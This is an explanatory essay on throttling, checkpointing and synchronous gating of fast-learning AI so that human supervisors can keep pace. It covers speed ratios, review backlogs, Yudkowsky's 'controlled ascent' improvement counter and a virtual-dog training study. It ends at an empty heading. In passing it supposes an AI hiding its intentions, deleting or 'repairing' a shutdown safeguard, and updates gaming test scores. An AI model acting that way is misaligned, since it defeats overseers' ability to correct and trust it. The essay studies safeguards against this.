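# Slowing or pausing a fast AI learner to match its human supervisors

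## Why a fast learner gets ahead of its human teachers

Slowing or pausing an AI system while it learns is a proposed safeguard for systems that learn faster than people can supervise them. A *learner* is an AI system whose internal state still changes with experience. Its learning algorithm, which programmers wrote, changes that state in small steps called *updates*. The signals that steer these updates come from the learner's surroundings, from automatic scoring, and from a *supervisor*, a person who praises, corrects, grades or answers the learner. The supervisor's signals are called *feedback*. A computer can make many updates in the time a person takes to put a sentence together, so the learner may have changed a good deal by the time a person replies to something it did.

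The difficulty is greatest for a system that never stops learning. A conventional language model learns during training, and its parameters then stay fixed while people use it. Human brains keep learning during use. Someone can hear a name and use it a minute later, and a person who lost this ability would have severe amnesia. Researchers call this ongoing learning continual learning. An AI capable of it would keep changing, so people could not examine a finished version once and then trust it.

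### Raising an AI like a child

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. One imagined route to it is "brain-like AGI", which would learn by the same principles as the human brain. Nobody has built one. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (Byrnes, 2026) describes the brain as a large learning system (chiefly the cortex) that starts almost from scratch, plus older structures (the hypothalamus and brainstem) that supply innate drives. These drives make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Their counterpart in a program is a reward function, which is code that scores what happens to the learner so that the learning algorithm can favour whatever raises the score.

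An AI that starts from scratch needs some kind of childhood. Kaj Sotala (2015), discussing his post *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts*, described one in which programmers would gradually raise the AI's power and intelligence. They would tell it what they considered good or bad, and it would form concepts close to human morality as it tried to earn approval. It might have a humanoid body at first. Sotala conceded that the plan needed time and that the AI's values would lean heavily towards those of its programmers.

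Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that a loving upbringing would not be enough. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in human homes, with affection and firm rules, and some of these attempts ended in terrible injuries. The same upbringing would have no effect on a rock. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made the point with an AI that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. Kind parents would not change its goal, because nothing inside it responds to kindness as a child does. An AI has to be designed to respond to good parenting. Byrnes also gives the example of MuZero, a game-learning program. If programmers permanently set its reward to zero, it will produce random outputs for ever and never develop a concern for justice.

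Others argue that for a sufficiently capable system, the training data and procedure matter more than the underlying machinery. They point out that successful AI systems tend to converge on similar internal concepts, and they expect values to converge similarly. Byrnes replies with another thought experiment. A robot running a chess-learning program wanders around a family home until it finds a chessboard, then spends its childhood playing chess against itself. The robot grows up in a human environment, but what it learns there depends on what the program was built to learn.

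Byrnes wants an AGI to have suitable social instincts first, and then suitable life experience. For the instincts, researchers would have to work out the brain circuits behind compassion and friendship and write something equivalent into the reward function. David Jilk and colleagues proposed in 2017 to raise an AGI in a family after that step. Byrnes thinks this would probably provide suitable life experience, but he doubts that it is necessary or practical.

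As a first approximation, he would mostly disregard the childhood environment. Children who move to a distant city often settle into habits that suit them better than the ones their parents taught, and a continually learning AGI would likewise adapt to the world it ends up in. But he recognizes exceptions. People from different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life, and severe childhood deprivation is an even stronger exception. An AGI might also take irreversible actions before the wider world had corrected its early lessons, or edit its own code to make a childhood desire permanent. On that argument, the early period deserves close supervision even if most of its effects would fade in a human.

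Much of the case for slowing a learner depends on how much of its supervision must be live. Byrnes gives more weight than most to learning by watching people. He cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who concluded that cultures rarely pass on skills through direct teaching. An AGI could watch recordings of people as fast as its hardware allowed. If Byrnes is right, a learner needs far fewer human replies than the comparison to a child taught by its parents suggests, though he still expects some interaction.

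### What a tutor adds

The case for active teaching starts from the distinction between potential and realised intelligence in *Raising AI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, 2014). Potential intelligence is the most a system could attain in its lifetime, and realised intelligence is what it shows at a given moment. A human baby has high potential but little realised intelligence. Good raising helps a system realise more of its potential, and sooner, so a well-raised system might reach a given level with less potential than a neglected one would need.

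Bieger and colleagues describe nine ways to help. A tutor can:

- add rewards for intermediate progress;
- split a task into parts;
- begin with easy versions;
- choose situations where the learner goes wrong;
- take over its movements, as a tennis coach guides a student's arm;
- demonstrate the task;
- call out the right action at each moment;
- explain the task beforehand;
- do the task alongside the learner.

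They tried the first seven on a very simple learner that kept a table of the reward it could expect from each action in each situation. It had to cross a 15-by-15 grid, solve a small sliding puzzle, or cross a smaller grid and then solve the puzzle. The tutored versions in their chart needed fewer training steps than the untutored one to behave perfectly, sometimes far fewer.

This is weak evidence about raising an AGI. Bieger and colleagues say that they offer illustrations, not an experimental study, and their chart shows only the cases where tutoring helped. Tutoring can also teach the wrong thing. For example, a chess player rewarded too generously for capturing pieces may put off a certain win to capture more of them.

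Their discussion also includes a small-scale example of the problem. A simulated learner may take thousands of steps a second, which no human tutor can match, so a tutor may impose an unwanted "speed limit" on the lesson. Training can then take longer even though it needs fewer steps. For example, a learner that needs a million steps and takes 1,000 a second finishes in about 17 minutes when working alone. If a tutor cuts the requirement to 10,000 steps but spends ten seconds responding to each, the lesson lasts almost 28 hours, about a hundred times as long.

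The speed difference affects some kinds of tutoring less than others. A tutor can prepare easy versions of a task in advance, and a learner can imitate someone who pays it no attention. But coaching needs a person who is present and reacting to what the learner has just done. Much of what people mean by bringing up a child is coaching of this kind, so the speed difference matters a great deal for the childhood proposal.

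### The speed ratio

*Wall-clock time* is time as it passes for people. *Learner time* is the amount of experience the learner goes through, expressed as the time a human would need for it. The speed ratio, S, is learner time divided by wall-clock time while the learner runs, so the experience that builds up during any wait is

learner time = S × wall-clock time.

*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Byrnes, 2021) takes an example from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whose "subjective years" are years of learner time. Thirty subjective years, roughly the time from birth to full adulthood, take three years of wall-clock time at S = 10 and 11 days at S = 1,000.

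At that higher ratio, a supervisor who takes only ten seconds to give a considered reply answers after 10,000 seconds of learner time, or about 2.8 hours. If the supervisor sleeps for eight hours while the learner keeps running, the learner goes through 8,000 hours of experience, or about 333 days.

| Wait by the clock | S = 10 | S = 100 | S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-second reply | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
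| A one-hour meeting | 10 hours | 4.2 days | 42 days |
| An eight-hour night | 3.3 days | 33 days | 333 days |
| A weekend, Friday 6 p.m. to Monday 9 a.m. | 26 days | 263 days | 7.2 years |

These figures assume that the learner has something to learn from while it waits for the reply. A learner that sat idle would learn nothing in that time.

Even at S = 1, a person could not score every thought the AI has. Byrnes supposes that an AGI running at human speed might have ten thoughts a second, and a human standing in for its innate drives would have to score each one. At S = 1,000, that becomes 10,000 scores a second. Human feedback can therefore apply only to stretches of behaviour, and the speed ratio determines how much experience each stretch contains.

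The value S = 1,000 is an assumption, since no brain-like AGI exists to measure. The evidence constrains S only loosely, and Byrnes's estimates vary. Silicon chips switch roughly ten million times faster than neurons. In the 2021 post, he supposed that engineers might be 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing the work among parallel processors, which leaves S = 100. More recently he has used a penalty of 10,000, which gives S = 1,000. In another discussion he expects S to be between 10 and 100.

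Byrnes also estimated S from an actual training run. AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the video game StarCraft II, trained for 14 days and used about a tenth of the computation that Cotra estimated for simulating a brain up to the age of 30. A run ten times as long would take 140 days, which puts S at about 80 if a brain-like algorithm divides among processors as well as AlphaStar did. But a comparison based on how fast supercomputers move data suggested that the machines of 2015 could not quite simulate a brain in real time, so S would have been below 1. Byrnes thinks that comparison overcounts the traffic between chips, but he says he is no expert on parallel computing.

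The hardware a learner needs is just as uncertain. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer of January 2023 could run a human-level AGI at human speed or better. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the computation required at about 3,000 times his figure. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would get a very different S depending on which estimate is closer to the truth.

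A system can also think fast without learning fast. A language model with fixed parameters may answer in a second what takes a person an hour, yet learn nothing lasting from it. A system that does learn may learn little from each experience. Cotra observed that many AI models already needed far more data than a human encounters in a lifetime. Byrnes answers that an algorithm copied from the brain should need about as much data as the brain does. This is plausible but depends on copying the right parts.

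In the table, S measures only how much experience the learner goes through, not how much it changes as a result. A learner running at S = 1,000 might need a hundred times as much experience as a child to absorb the same lesson. During a ten-second wait, it would go through 2.8 hours of experience and learn what a child would learn in 100 seconds. Its caregivers would still fall behind, but by a factor of ten instead of a thousand.

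### Ways to close the gap

Sotala raised this difficulty in 2015 in the discussion under his post, remarking that an extended childhood "gets tricky" in a hard takeoff, meaning a very rapid rise from modest to superhuman ability. A commenter agreed, adding that an AI at about the level of a human child could begin to teach itself, mainly by reading, at many times human speed. The commenter concluded that people would need ways to speed up human interaction and supervision to match.

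Better tools might let a supervisor take in more of the learner's behaviour, but they will not make anyone think a thousand times faster. Adding people helps too. Byrnes suggests that ten copies of an AGI could each talk to a different person for an hour, and engineers could then merge what the copies learned. He expects this to work almost as well as ten conversations in a row, especially if the topics differ, although no copy could build on what another had just heard. Caregivers working in shifts would also eliminate the 333-day night. But even with a thousand supervisors on duty, a learner at S = 1,000 still waits 2.8 hours of its own time for a ten-second answer.

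A program can also stand in for the supervisor. Bieger and colleagues suggest specialised AI tutors. Another option is a reward model, which is trained on human judgements and can score the learner when no person is present. These programs can keep up with the learner, but they pass on their own mistakes just as quickly. If one AI teaches the next, people still have to make the first one trustworthy.

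The remaining response is to slow or pause the learner by running it at a lower speed, stopping it at saved points, or barring further learning until a person has replied. A brain-like AGI would keep changing as it ran, so Byrnes asks whether people would have to keep pausing it to re-examine what it had come to believe and want.

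## Throttling, checkpointing and synchronous gating

"Pausing" can mean several things for a system that thinks, acts and learns at the same time. A programmer might stop a learner from learning but let it keep talking, or freeze it completely while the kettle beside its robot body comes to the boil. Four clocks help to tell such cases apart:

- The thinking clock advances when the learner computes what to do.
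- The action clock advances when something the learner does reaches its surroundings.
- The update clock advances with each update.
- The world clock advances as the surroundings change, whatever the learner is doing.

The real world keeps wall-clock time, but a simulated world runs at whatever speed its programmers choose.

### The three devices

*Throttling* slows the learner's thinking, actions and updates by the same factor without stopping any of them. A learner throttled from S = 1,000 to S = 10 does everything a hundred times more slowly. Throttling doesn't require the supervisor to do anything, so at S = 10 the learner still gets 3.3 days ahead during an eight-hour night.

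*Checkpointing* means saving the learner's full state. Saving does not affect any of the four clocks, except briefly while it runs. It is useful because programmers can later stop the learner's thinking, actions and updates together and restart them from the same point, or return the learner to an earlier point. Returning the learner to an earlier point does not also return the world to that point, unless the world is a simulation whose state the programmers saved too.

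*Synchronous gating* stops the update clock at the end of each stretch of learning until a supervisor responds. A strict gate also stops the thinking and action clocks, while a looser one lets the learner keep thinking and acting with what it already knows.

| | Thinking | Actions | Updates | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Slower | Slower | Slower | Goes on |
| Stopping at a checkpoint | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Goes on |
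| Returning to an earlier checkpoint | Set back | Past actions stand | Set back | Goes on |
| Synchronous gating | Depends on the gate | Depends on the gate | Stopped until a person responds | Goes on |

A gate can operate without checkpoints, but a supervisor who dislikes what the learner has become then has no earlier version to return to. The gate is needed too, because checkpoints alone would only record development that nobody supervised.

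### Hard cases

Suppose a gate stops a learner's updates but lets it think during a ten-minute review. At S = 1,000, that gives it almost seven days of thought. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* points out that a language model with fixed parameters can still change its behaviour through its memory or the text in front of it. A learner that writes notes to itself during the review could therefore build up a week of unchecked conclusions and absorb them as soon as its updates resume. Programmers could erase whatever the learner produced during the wait or add it to the material for the next review. In a brain-like AGI, they might not be able to separate thinking from updating, since thinking about something usually changes what a brain remembers.

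Pausing a learner is much easier when it learns in a simulation that pauses with it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward, have long relied on such pauses. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call this arrangement turn-based. As in chess, the environment waits while the program chooses an action, and the program then waits for the environment's response. If programmers freeze the learner and its simulated world together, the learner loses nothing and cannot detect the pause. The same is true of throttling if the simulation slows by the same factor.

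People outside the simulation still grow older while the learner waits. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar situation in timed versions of the board games Hex and Go, where the board stays the same while the player thinks but the player's clock runs down. Likewise, nothing in the simulated world of a gated childhood deteriorates while the learner waits, but the wait uses up the developer's time.

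The real world keeps changing while a learner is paused, so a robot controlled by one needs a plan for what to do in the meantime. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) observes that designers must define what happens when the program has not chosen an action. Muppidi and colleagues let the world advance one frame at a time and apply a default, usually "do nothing", if no action has arrived. Doing nothing is a poor default for a robot carrying a pan of hot oil. Their programs for Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake had a better option, a quick "reflex" that picked an action in about two milliseconds and kept playing while a slower planner searched for a good move. A gated robot could likewise use a fixed set of reflexes to put the pan down.

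In the real world, throttling may make a learner act less well as well as learn more slowly, because it can do less computation between one event and the next. It may be worse at catching a ball, for example. Muppidi and colleagues found that their planner chose better moves in Pac-Man when it had more search steps, but the ghosts keep moving while it searches. Ramstedt and Pal also found that Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used learning algorithm, did worse when the world moved on by a single time step while the program chose its action. They tested simulated bodies, and a program designed for the delay did better, so the loss depends partly on design. Still, a learner that will practise in the real world should probably learn at the speed at which it will have to act.

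The world clock also limits how much a learner gains from speed. A robot at S = 1,000 can think for 1,000 seconds about each second of a conversation, but it still hears the conversation at normal speed. To gain experience faster, it needs a simulation, recordings or another source that can run faster than real time.

### The gating loop

Synchronous gating with checkpoints works as a loop:

1. **Run.** The learner learns until it reaches a limit that the supervisor set in advance.
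2. **Save.** The system stops the learner's updates and saves its full state.
3. **Review.** The supervisor looks at what the learner did, talks to it or tests it. A copy with its updates switched off is best for this, because questioning the original would teach it something.
4. **Decide.** The supervisor lets the learner continue, corrects it, or rolls it back to the last approved state.

Correcting the learner also changes what it has learned, so the supervisor needs to check the result before learning continues. After a rollback, the supervisor has to change the training material, environment or reward, or the learner may make the same mistake again.

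Current proposals for self-improving AI contain much the same loop. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends isolating a changed version from the active system until it has been tested, and recording each version's ancestry so that people can recover an older one. It also separates the power to approve a change from the power to propose one, which means that a gated learner must have no way to open the gate itself.

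It is harder to decide how much evidence the supervisor should demand. A gate might admit a new version only if tests show with confidence that it is better than the old one. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ma and Wu tried such gates on a simple pushing task. A cautious statistical test admitted none of the proposed updates. A less cautious test admitted 31.6% of them when the learner had 2,000 practice episodes in each stage. In separate runs, the learner did best when it adopted every update without a gate.

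This task was artificial and had no dangerous updates to catch, so it could show only the drawbacks of a gate. Still, it is a reason not to demand proof of progress during a learner's childhood. On most days a child makes no improvement that a test would detect. A supervisor would do better to look for signs of harm and otherwise let learning continue. Because an average can hide harm, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends checking each task separately for skills the new version has lost.

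Rolling back a learner doesn't undo its effects on the world, such as an object it crushed. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents, compares the time human review takes with the time in which an action can still be undone. If people usually need ten minutes to respond and a payment becomes final after two, their review comes too late. Such actions need approval beforehand, even if the learner's updates already go through a gate.

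Saved states can also help with mistakes the supervisor misses at the time. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed a "flight recorder" for this. It requires hardware that always does the same thing given the same inputs, and a record of every input and its exact timing. Researchers could then reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment. An AI that had decided to hide its intentions would have to fool every tool invented later, because researchers could always go back to the moment the thought first appeared.

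Yudkowsky expected the full version to be too expensive for all but the richest projects. Checking an AI's entire history takes as much computation as the original run. Frequent checkpoints greatly reduce the computation needed to examine one moment, because the computer only has to rerun the time since the last save. With a save after each day of learner time, the rerun takes at most 86.4 seconds at S = 1,000. Yudkowsky recommended frequent snapshots to projects that could not afford more, although a snapshot may miss the moment of interest.

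### What the waiting does to training time

Take a learner with S = 1,000 that must stop for a ten-minute review after each day of learner time. The day takes 86.4 seconds. One turn of the loop therefore lasts 686.4 seconds, and the learner is idle for about 87% of it. Let T be the learner time in each stretch and r the wall-clock time of the review. The speed ratio after allowing for waits is

effective ratio = T ÷ (T/S + r).

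With reviews, the learner's effective speedup is 86,400 ÷ 686.4, or about 126. If reviewers work round the clock, eighteen years of learner time takes about 52 days, including 1,096 hours of reviewing, compared with six and a half days without reviews.

If one person does all the reviewing in a 40-hour week, and the learner stays paused at night and on weekends, the same childhood takes about 31 weeks and the effective ratio falls to about 30. This is still much faster than a human childhood, and the reviewing costs one salary.

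The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the reviewing continuous.

| Case | Effective ratio | Eighteen years take | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 126 | 52 days | 1,096 hours |
| S = 100 | 59 | 111 days | 1,096 hours |
| S = 1,000,000 | 144 | 46 days | 1,096 hours |
| Each review takes an hour | 23 | 280 days | 6,575 hours |
| One review per week of learner time | 502 | 13 days | 157 hours |
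| One review in five ends in a rollback | 101 | 65 days | 1,370 hours |

Making the learner a thousand times faster saves only six days. As S grows, the effective ratio approaches T/r, and faster hardware cannot raise it above that limit. In the basic example the limit is 144, because a supervisor covers 24 hours of experience in ten minutes. If supervisors watched everything at normal speed, the learner could grow up no faster than a child.

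Ten minutes is enough for a summary, some samples and a short conversation, but the supervisor won't see anything they don't sample. Longer stretches between reviews save a lot of time, but each day of learning gets less review. With a weekly review, a bad lesson learned on Monday can become entrenched by Sunday.

Throttling the learner to S = 126 would produce the same 52-day childhood and keep the hardware busy throughout, but the learner would keep accumulating experience during reviews. It would go through another 21 hours of experience during a ten-minute review, and 42 days during an eight-hour night without supervision. Throttling limits only how quickly unreviewed learning builds up, whereas the gate limits the total to one day of experience.

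The gate does not limit how often supervisors are wrong. Daily review over an eighteen-year childhood means about 6,575 reviews. If the learner picks up something harmful on one day in a hundred, and reviewers miss one such day in ten, about seven harmful days get through. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies the extreme case of a gate that must pass an endless series of good changes. To keep the total risk bounded, the chance of passing a bad change must shrink fast enough that all the chances add up to a finite number, which rules out a fixed error rate, however small. Reviewers of a childhood do not need to become ever more accurate, because the childhood ends, but a learner that never stops learning would need something better than a daily check of constant quality.

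### When review falls behind

Without the gate, a learner running at S = 1,000 goes through 1,000 days of experience in each day of wall-clock time. A supervisor who works eight hours of that day and spends ten minutes on each learner-day can review 48 of them. By the time the learner has eighteen years of experience, the supervisor has reviewed the first ten months.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a general rule for this kind of failure. Review keeps up only while

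V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the reviewer time that each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. Unfinished work joins a backlog:

next backlog = max(0, backlog + new review work − capacity).

If new work arrives faster on average than the supervisors can handle it, the backlog grows without limit. Better organisation cannot prevent this, because reordering the queue does not reduce the amount of work in it.

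Hiring more supervisors can stop the backlog from growing, since twenty-one of them working eight-hour shifts could review 1,000 learner-days a day. But extra people do not shorten the wait for any one verdict, which would still arrive about a week late in learner time. Hiring also has trouble keeping up with compound growth. In Naito's example, where review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years.

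Naito applies his theoretical argument to patent offices, courts and scientific journals, which cannot control how much people send them. A developer, however, can set a learner's speed. With a single supervisor, an average of S = 48 would keep learner and supervisor in balance. A synchronous gate maintains this balance automatically, since the learner cannot produce a new day until someone has dealt with the previous one. The backlog never exceeds one item, and a learner that is too fast idles while it waits.

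Idle time is expensive, and supervisors can always reduce it by reviewing less carefully. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted had lower average validity. Reviews at a gate could decline in the same way. If a day of learning needs an hour of review but the schedule allows ten minutes, the gate will still open on time, with five-sixths of the review undone.

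A developer might have another AI prepare summaries for the supervisor. *Queue & AI* (2026) models human teams that check AI output and concludes that AI can rescue an overloaded team only if it reduces the total human attention required, including the work of repairing errors the reviewer missed. For a gated learner, a summary that saves five minutes a day is not worth using if it often omits early signs of a problem that later requires a rollback of several weeks.

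### Controlled ascent

The worked example pauses the learner after a fixed amount of learner time, but there are other ways to decide when to stop. In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed one for a self-improving AI that he wanted to be "Friendly", meaning that it benefits people and does not harm them. He worried that how soon an AI can begin a very rapid rise in ability depends on its computing power and its skill at rewriting its own code, not on how well its programmers have taught it to be Friendly. If the AI could begin that rise before it had been taught well enough, it should wait while the programmers caught up. Yudkowsky summed this up as "Slow down and ask for directions" and called the temporary delay a "controlled ascent".

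He thought this was an ordinary programming job for a simple AI. His example resembles Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's early program that improved its own rules of thumb. An "improvements counter" goes up whenever the system creates or improves such a rule, successfully adjusts a setting or makes a discovery. If 1,000 improvements a day is normal, the basic version alerts the programmers, saves itself and shuts down when it makes 50,000 within 24 hours. It checks the counter after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour.

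Yudkowsky preferred a version that ignores the 24 hours and counts only improvements that no programmer has validated. Programmers validate improvements with a command that approves everything up to, say, half an hour ago. Unlike a limit in hours, this version distinguishes a supervised surge from an unsupervised one. If programmers approve the day's work every evening, a system on its normal schedule never comes near the limit. If it suddenly makes 10,000 improvements an hour while they watch, they can keep approving and let it run at full speed. If they all go on holiday for two weeks, the system can make its usual 14,000 improvements without stopping, but a surge past 50,000 will halt it until they return.

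He also decided that an immediate shutdown was too drastic. At 10,000 unvalidated improvements, the system might send an early alert. At 50,000, it stays awake but stops trying to improve itself. Some learning may continue automatically, so the count can still rise. If the count reaches 51,000, the system saves itself and shuts down. In terms of the four clocks, this synchronous gate first stops the updates the system can control, and stops its thinking and acting only if that fails.

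Yudkowsky acknowledged that the counter records the number of improvements but not their quality, and that it would miss a system that rose to general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. He still recommended it for every self-improving system, estimating that it would provide 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort.

His other difficulty concerns a system clever enough to read its own code. It might mistake the counter for a bug and delete it, or notice that something had switched off its self-improvement and regard this as a fault to repair. He argued that past a certain level of maturity, a safeguard has to make sense in terms of the AI's own goals. The programmers would therefore explain that the AI is fallible, and that too much self-improvement without outside guidance may make it less Friendly. The AI should see further improvement as slightly undesirable once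 the count passes the limit, and as highly undesirable past 51,000. It should keep the improvements it has already made, and understand that it cannot replace the programmers' guidance with its own guess at what they would say.

For AIs between these two levels of maturity, he suggested using both methods. The AI would have goals to stop improving at 50,000 and to shut down at 51,000. Separate code would shut it down at 51,050 if it had done neither.

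This justification works only for a temporary delay. Yudkowsky thought that a permanent one was "probably impossible to justify in any normative goal system", meaning any goal system that works as it should. He said the same of a series of temporary delays that the AI came to see as an excuse for lost nerve. This follows from the rest of his scheme, in which the AI wants to improve because it expects to do more good afterwards, and accepts a delay because guidance is coming. If the guidance will never come, the AI has no reason of its own to wait.

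The institute that published Yudkowsky's work, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has since become much more supportive of long delays. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, from its technical governance team, propose an international agreement to halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. This does not directly contradict Yudkowsky's earlier argument, because the agreement would bind governments and developers, so nobody would have to persuade an AI to accept it, and the halt would have a condition for ending.

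Controlled ascent was a design on paper, with illustrative numbers. Its limit of fifty ordinary days' worth of improvement is a generous margin for a program that advances at the pace of its programmers. But if a learner at S = 1,000 makes 1,000 improvements per day of learner time, it reaches that limit in 72 minutes of human time. Counting unreviewed learning still makes sense at this speed, but the threshold has to be much lower.

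### Clock time, updates or behaviour

Clock time is the easiest trigger to use and the hardest to dispute. It requires no measurement of the learner and gives supervisors a timetable. But it has almost nothing to do with how much the learner changes, which is what it is supposed to limit. A learner may change a great deal in one hour and not at all in the next. Developers use clock time when they have no better measure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since replaced, called for a fuller safety assessment when a model's "effective compute" (a measure combining computing power with better methods) had grown fourfold on tests in risky areas, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no more precise way to estimate their effect.

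Counting updates is better suited to a learner whose speed varies, because the count stops when the learner is idle and rises faster when it speeds up. But updates vary in size. A programmer can have the learner make one update after each experience or a single larger one after a hundred, and the count will differ a hundredfold even though the learner learns much the same thing. Supervisors must therefore reset the threshold whenever the learner or its settings change. Yudkowsky's "improvements" were closer to what matters than raw updates are, because each had to be a discovery or a successful change. But a neural network learns by slightly adjusting millions of numbers, and there is no obvious way to identify improvements among those adjustments.

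The size of the change in behaviour is the measure closest to what a supervisor cares about. The learner could take a fixed set of tests at each save, with its updates off, and stop when its answers differ too much from those of the last approved version. The comparison must be with the approved version, not the previous save, because a learner that changed its answers by 1% at each save could stay within a 5% limit every time while its total change grew far larger.

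This trigger can miss changes in the learner that its tests do not cover. The risk can grow if the tests also decide which updates are kept. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows mathematically that accepted updates can raise a measured score in every round while the true score falls. Supervisors can reduce this danger by keeping the trigger tests out of training and changing some of them regularly. The tests also take time, although a fast learner can answer thousands of questions in the time a person takes to read one.

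Three imaginary cases show how the triggers differ.

| What happens between reviews | Weekly review | Limit of 50,000 updates | Limit on behavioural change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner sits idle for a week | Stops it for nothing | Lets it continue | Lets it continue |
| It makes 60,000 small updates in one night | May stop it days too late | Stops it during the night | Stops it if the changes add up on the tests |
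| One update changes how it treats people | May stop it days too late | Probably misses it | Stops it if a test covers the change |

No single measure in the table catches everything, so it makes sense to use all three and stop at whichever limit comes first. The count is quick enough to check after every update, as Yudkowsky wanted, and the behavioural tests can run at each save. The clock stops the learner if a broken counter or a bad set of tests would otherwise let it run indefinitely.

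Current rules for developers already combine different kinds of trigger, but these usually prompt an assessment rather than a pause. In the EU's voluntary code of practice for advanced AI models, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, calls for lighter tests at points that developers may define by time, training compute, stage of development or user access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold that, like Yudkowsky's original improvements counter, compares a rate to a norm. It applies if the rate of AI progress doubles and the automation of AI research is plausibly a major cause. Unlike the counter, it measures capability and so takes account of quality. But it calls for stronger safety measures and sets no automatic stop, and a company can recognise a doubled rate only after much of the progress has happened.

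A trigger can also depend on what the learner is about to do. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, John Schulman suggested a "leash" that would make capable systems ask for human approval whenever they faced an important decision. This protects against irreversible actions better than any limit on learning, because the request comes before the harm. However, the system has to enforce the leash itself and recognise which decisions are important, which a learner early in training may do poorly.

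## Whether people teach better when the learner slows down

Slowing a learner down gives its supervisors more time, but they may not teach better. In many experiments, people have trained a program by praising, correcting or guiding it, but few of these experiments varied the program's speed. The most direct test used a virtual dog.

### A dog that slows down when unsure

In *A Need for Speed*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to train a virtual dog by reward and punishment. The dog moved one square at a time through a simulated house with coloured rooms, chairs and bags. Each trainer saw a command, such as "move the blue chair to the purple room", and had to get the dog to carry it out.

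The dog's program assigned a probability to each task the trainer might have in mind and updated these probabilities as feedback came in. It then made the best move for the most likely task. The program also treated silence as evidence, because some trainers say nothing when the dog does well and others say nothing when it does badly. If the dog moves too quickly, the program may mistake a slow reaction for silence meant as feedback.

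In a pilot study, the researchers tried fixed speeds between 0.5 and 2 seconds per step. The fastest was close to the limit of human reactions, since average response times run from about 0.54 to 1.09 seconds. A slower dog needed more time to learn, but it took fewer steps and received more explicit feedback, meaning actual rewards and punishments. Peng and colleagues then designed a dog that would slow down only when it was unsure what to do next. They measured its uncertainty by entropy:

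H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a).

Here p(a) is the probability that action a is the best next move, given all the feedback so far, and the sum covers every possible action. To find p(a), the program adds up the probabilities of all the tasks for which a would be the best move. H is zero if the program is certain of the next move and about 1.39 if four moves are equally likely. A second formula turns H into T, the number of seconds per step:

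T = 0.5 + 1.5 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5))).

When the program gives one move a 100% chance of being best, the dog takes a step about every half second. A step takes 0.72 seconds if the chances are split 90% to 10% between two moves, and 1.81 seconds if they are split evenly. The delay depends only on uncertainty about the next move, which can be low even when the trainer's goal is still unclear. In a long corridor with one exit, for example, every possible task may call for the same move, so the dog moves quickly.

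In the main experiment, sixty people each trained two dogs in the same three houses. Some dogs always took 0.5 seconds per step, some always took 2 seconds, and some varied their speed according to the formula. Half of the sessions with a variable-speed dog began with an explanation that its behaviour reflected its confidence.

The variable-speed dog learned a task in significantly fewer steps than the fast dog, and in about as many as the slow one. It took significantly less time than the slow dog and not significantly more than the fast one. In one of the houses, it took less time than the fast dog. The share of tasks that people taught successfully did not differ significantly between the three dogs.

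People also gave the variable-speed dog more explicit feedback when it moved slowly than when it moved quickly. In total, it received about as much as the fast dog, although it took fewer steps. One trainer reported feeling less stressed when the dog slowed down, because there was time to decide whether to reward or punish it. Explaining the changes in speed led to still more feedback but barely changed accuracy, time or the number of steps.

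Of the 86.7% of trainers who expressed a preference, 73% still chose the dog with a constant speed, which they found easier to predict or control. Many of those who preferred the variable-speed dog said it was responsive and showed them how much it understood. A developer who relied only on supervisors' preferences could therefore choose a setting that makes teaching less efficient.

The experiment is good evidence that people respond differently when they have an extra second, and that a learner can avoid much of the delay by slowing down selectively. But its speeds differed only by a factor of four, and even the fast dog moved at close to human reaction speed. The result therefore applies to a learner that already runs at roughly human speed. It does not show how much people gain when a developer slows a learner from S = 1,000 to S = 10, because at either speed most of what the learner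 does is over before anyone can respond.

The tasks were also easy to judge. A trainer could see at a glance whether the dog was heading for the right room, and the house did not change while the dog waited. A caregiver might need hours of observation to tell whether a learner is becoming dishonest. Extra time could help more in that case than it did with the dog, or not at all if the caregiver doesn't know what to look for.

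A learner's speed also shouldn't depend entirely on its own confidence. Under the entropy rule, a dog that is sure of the wrong room walks there at top speed. When a learner is taught over a long period, the most dangerous lessons may be those it learned without any doubt, and the rule would give supervisors the least time to notice them.

### Stopping the game to teach

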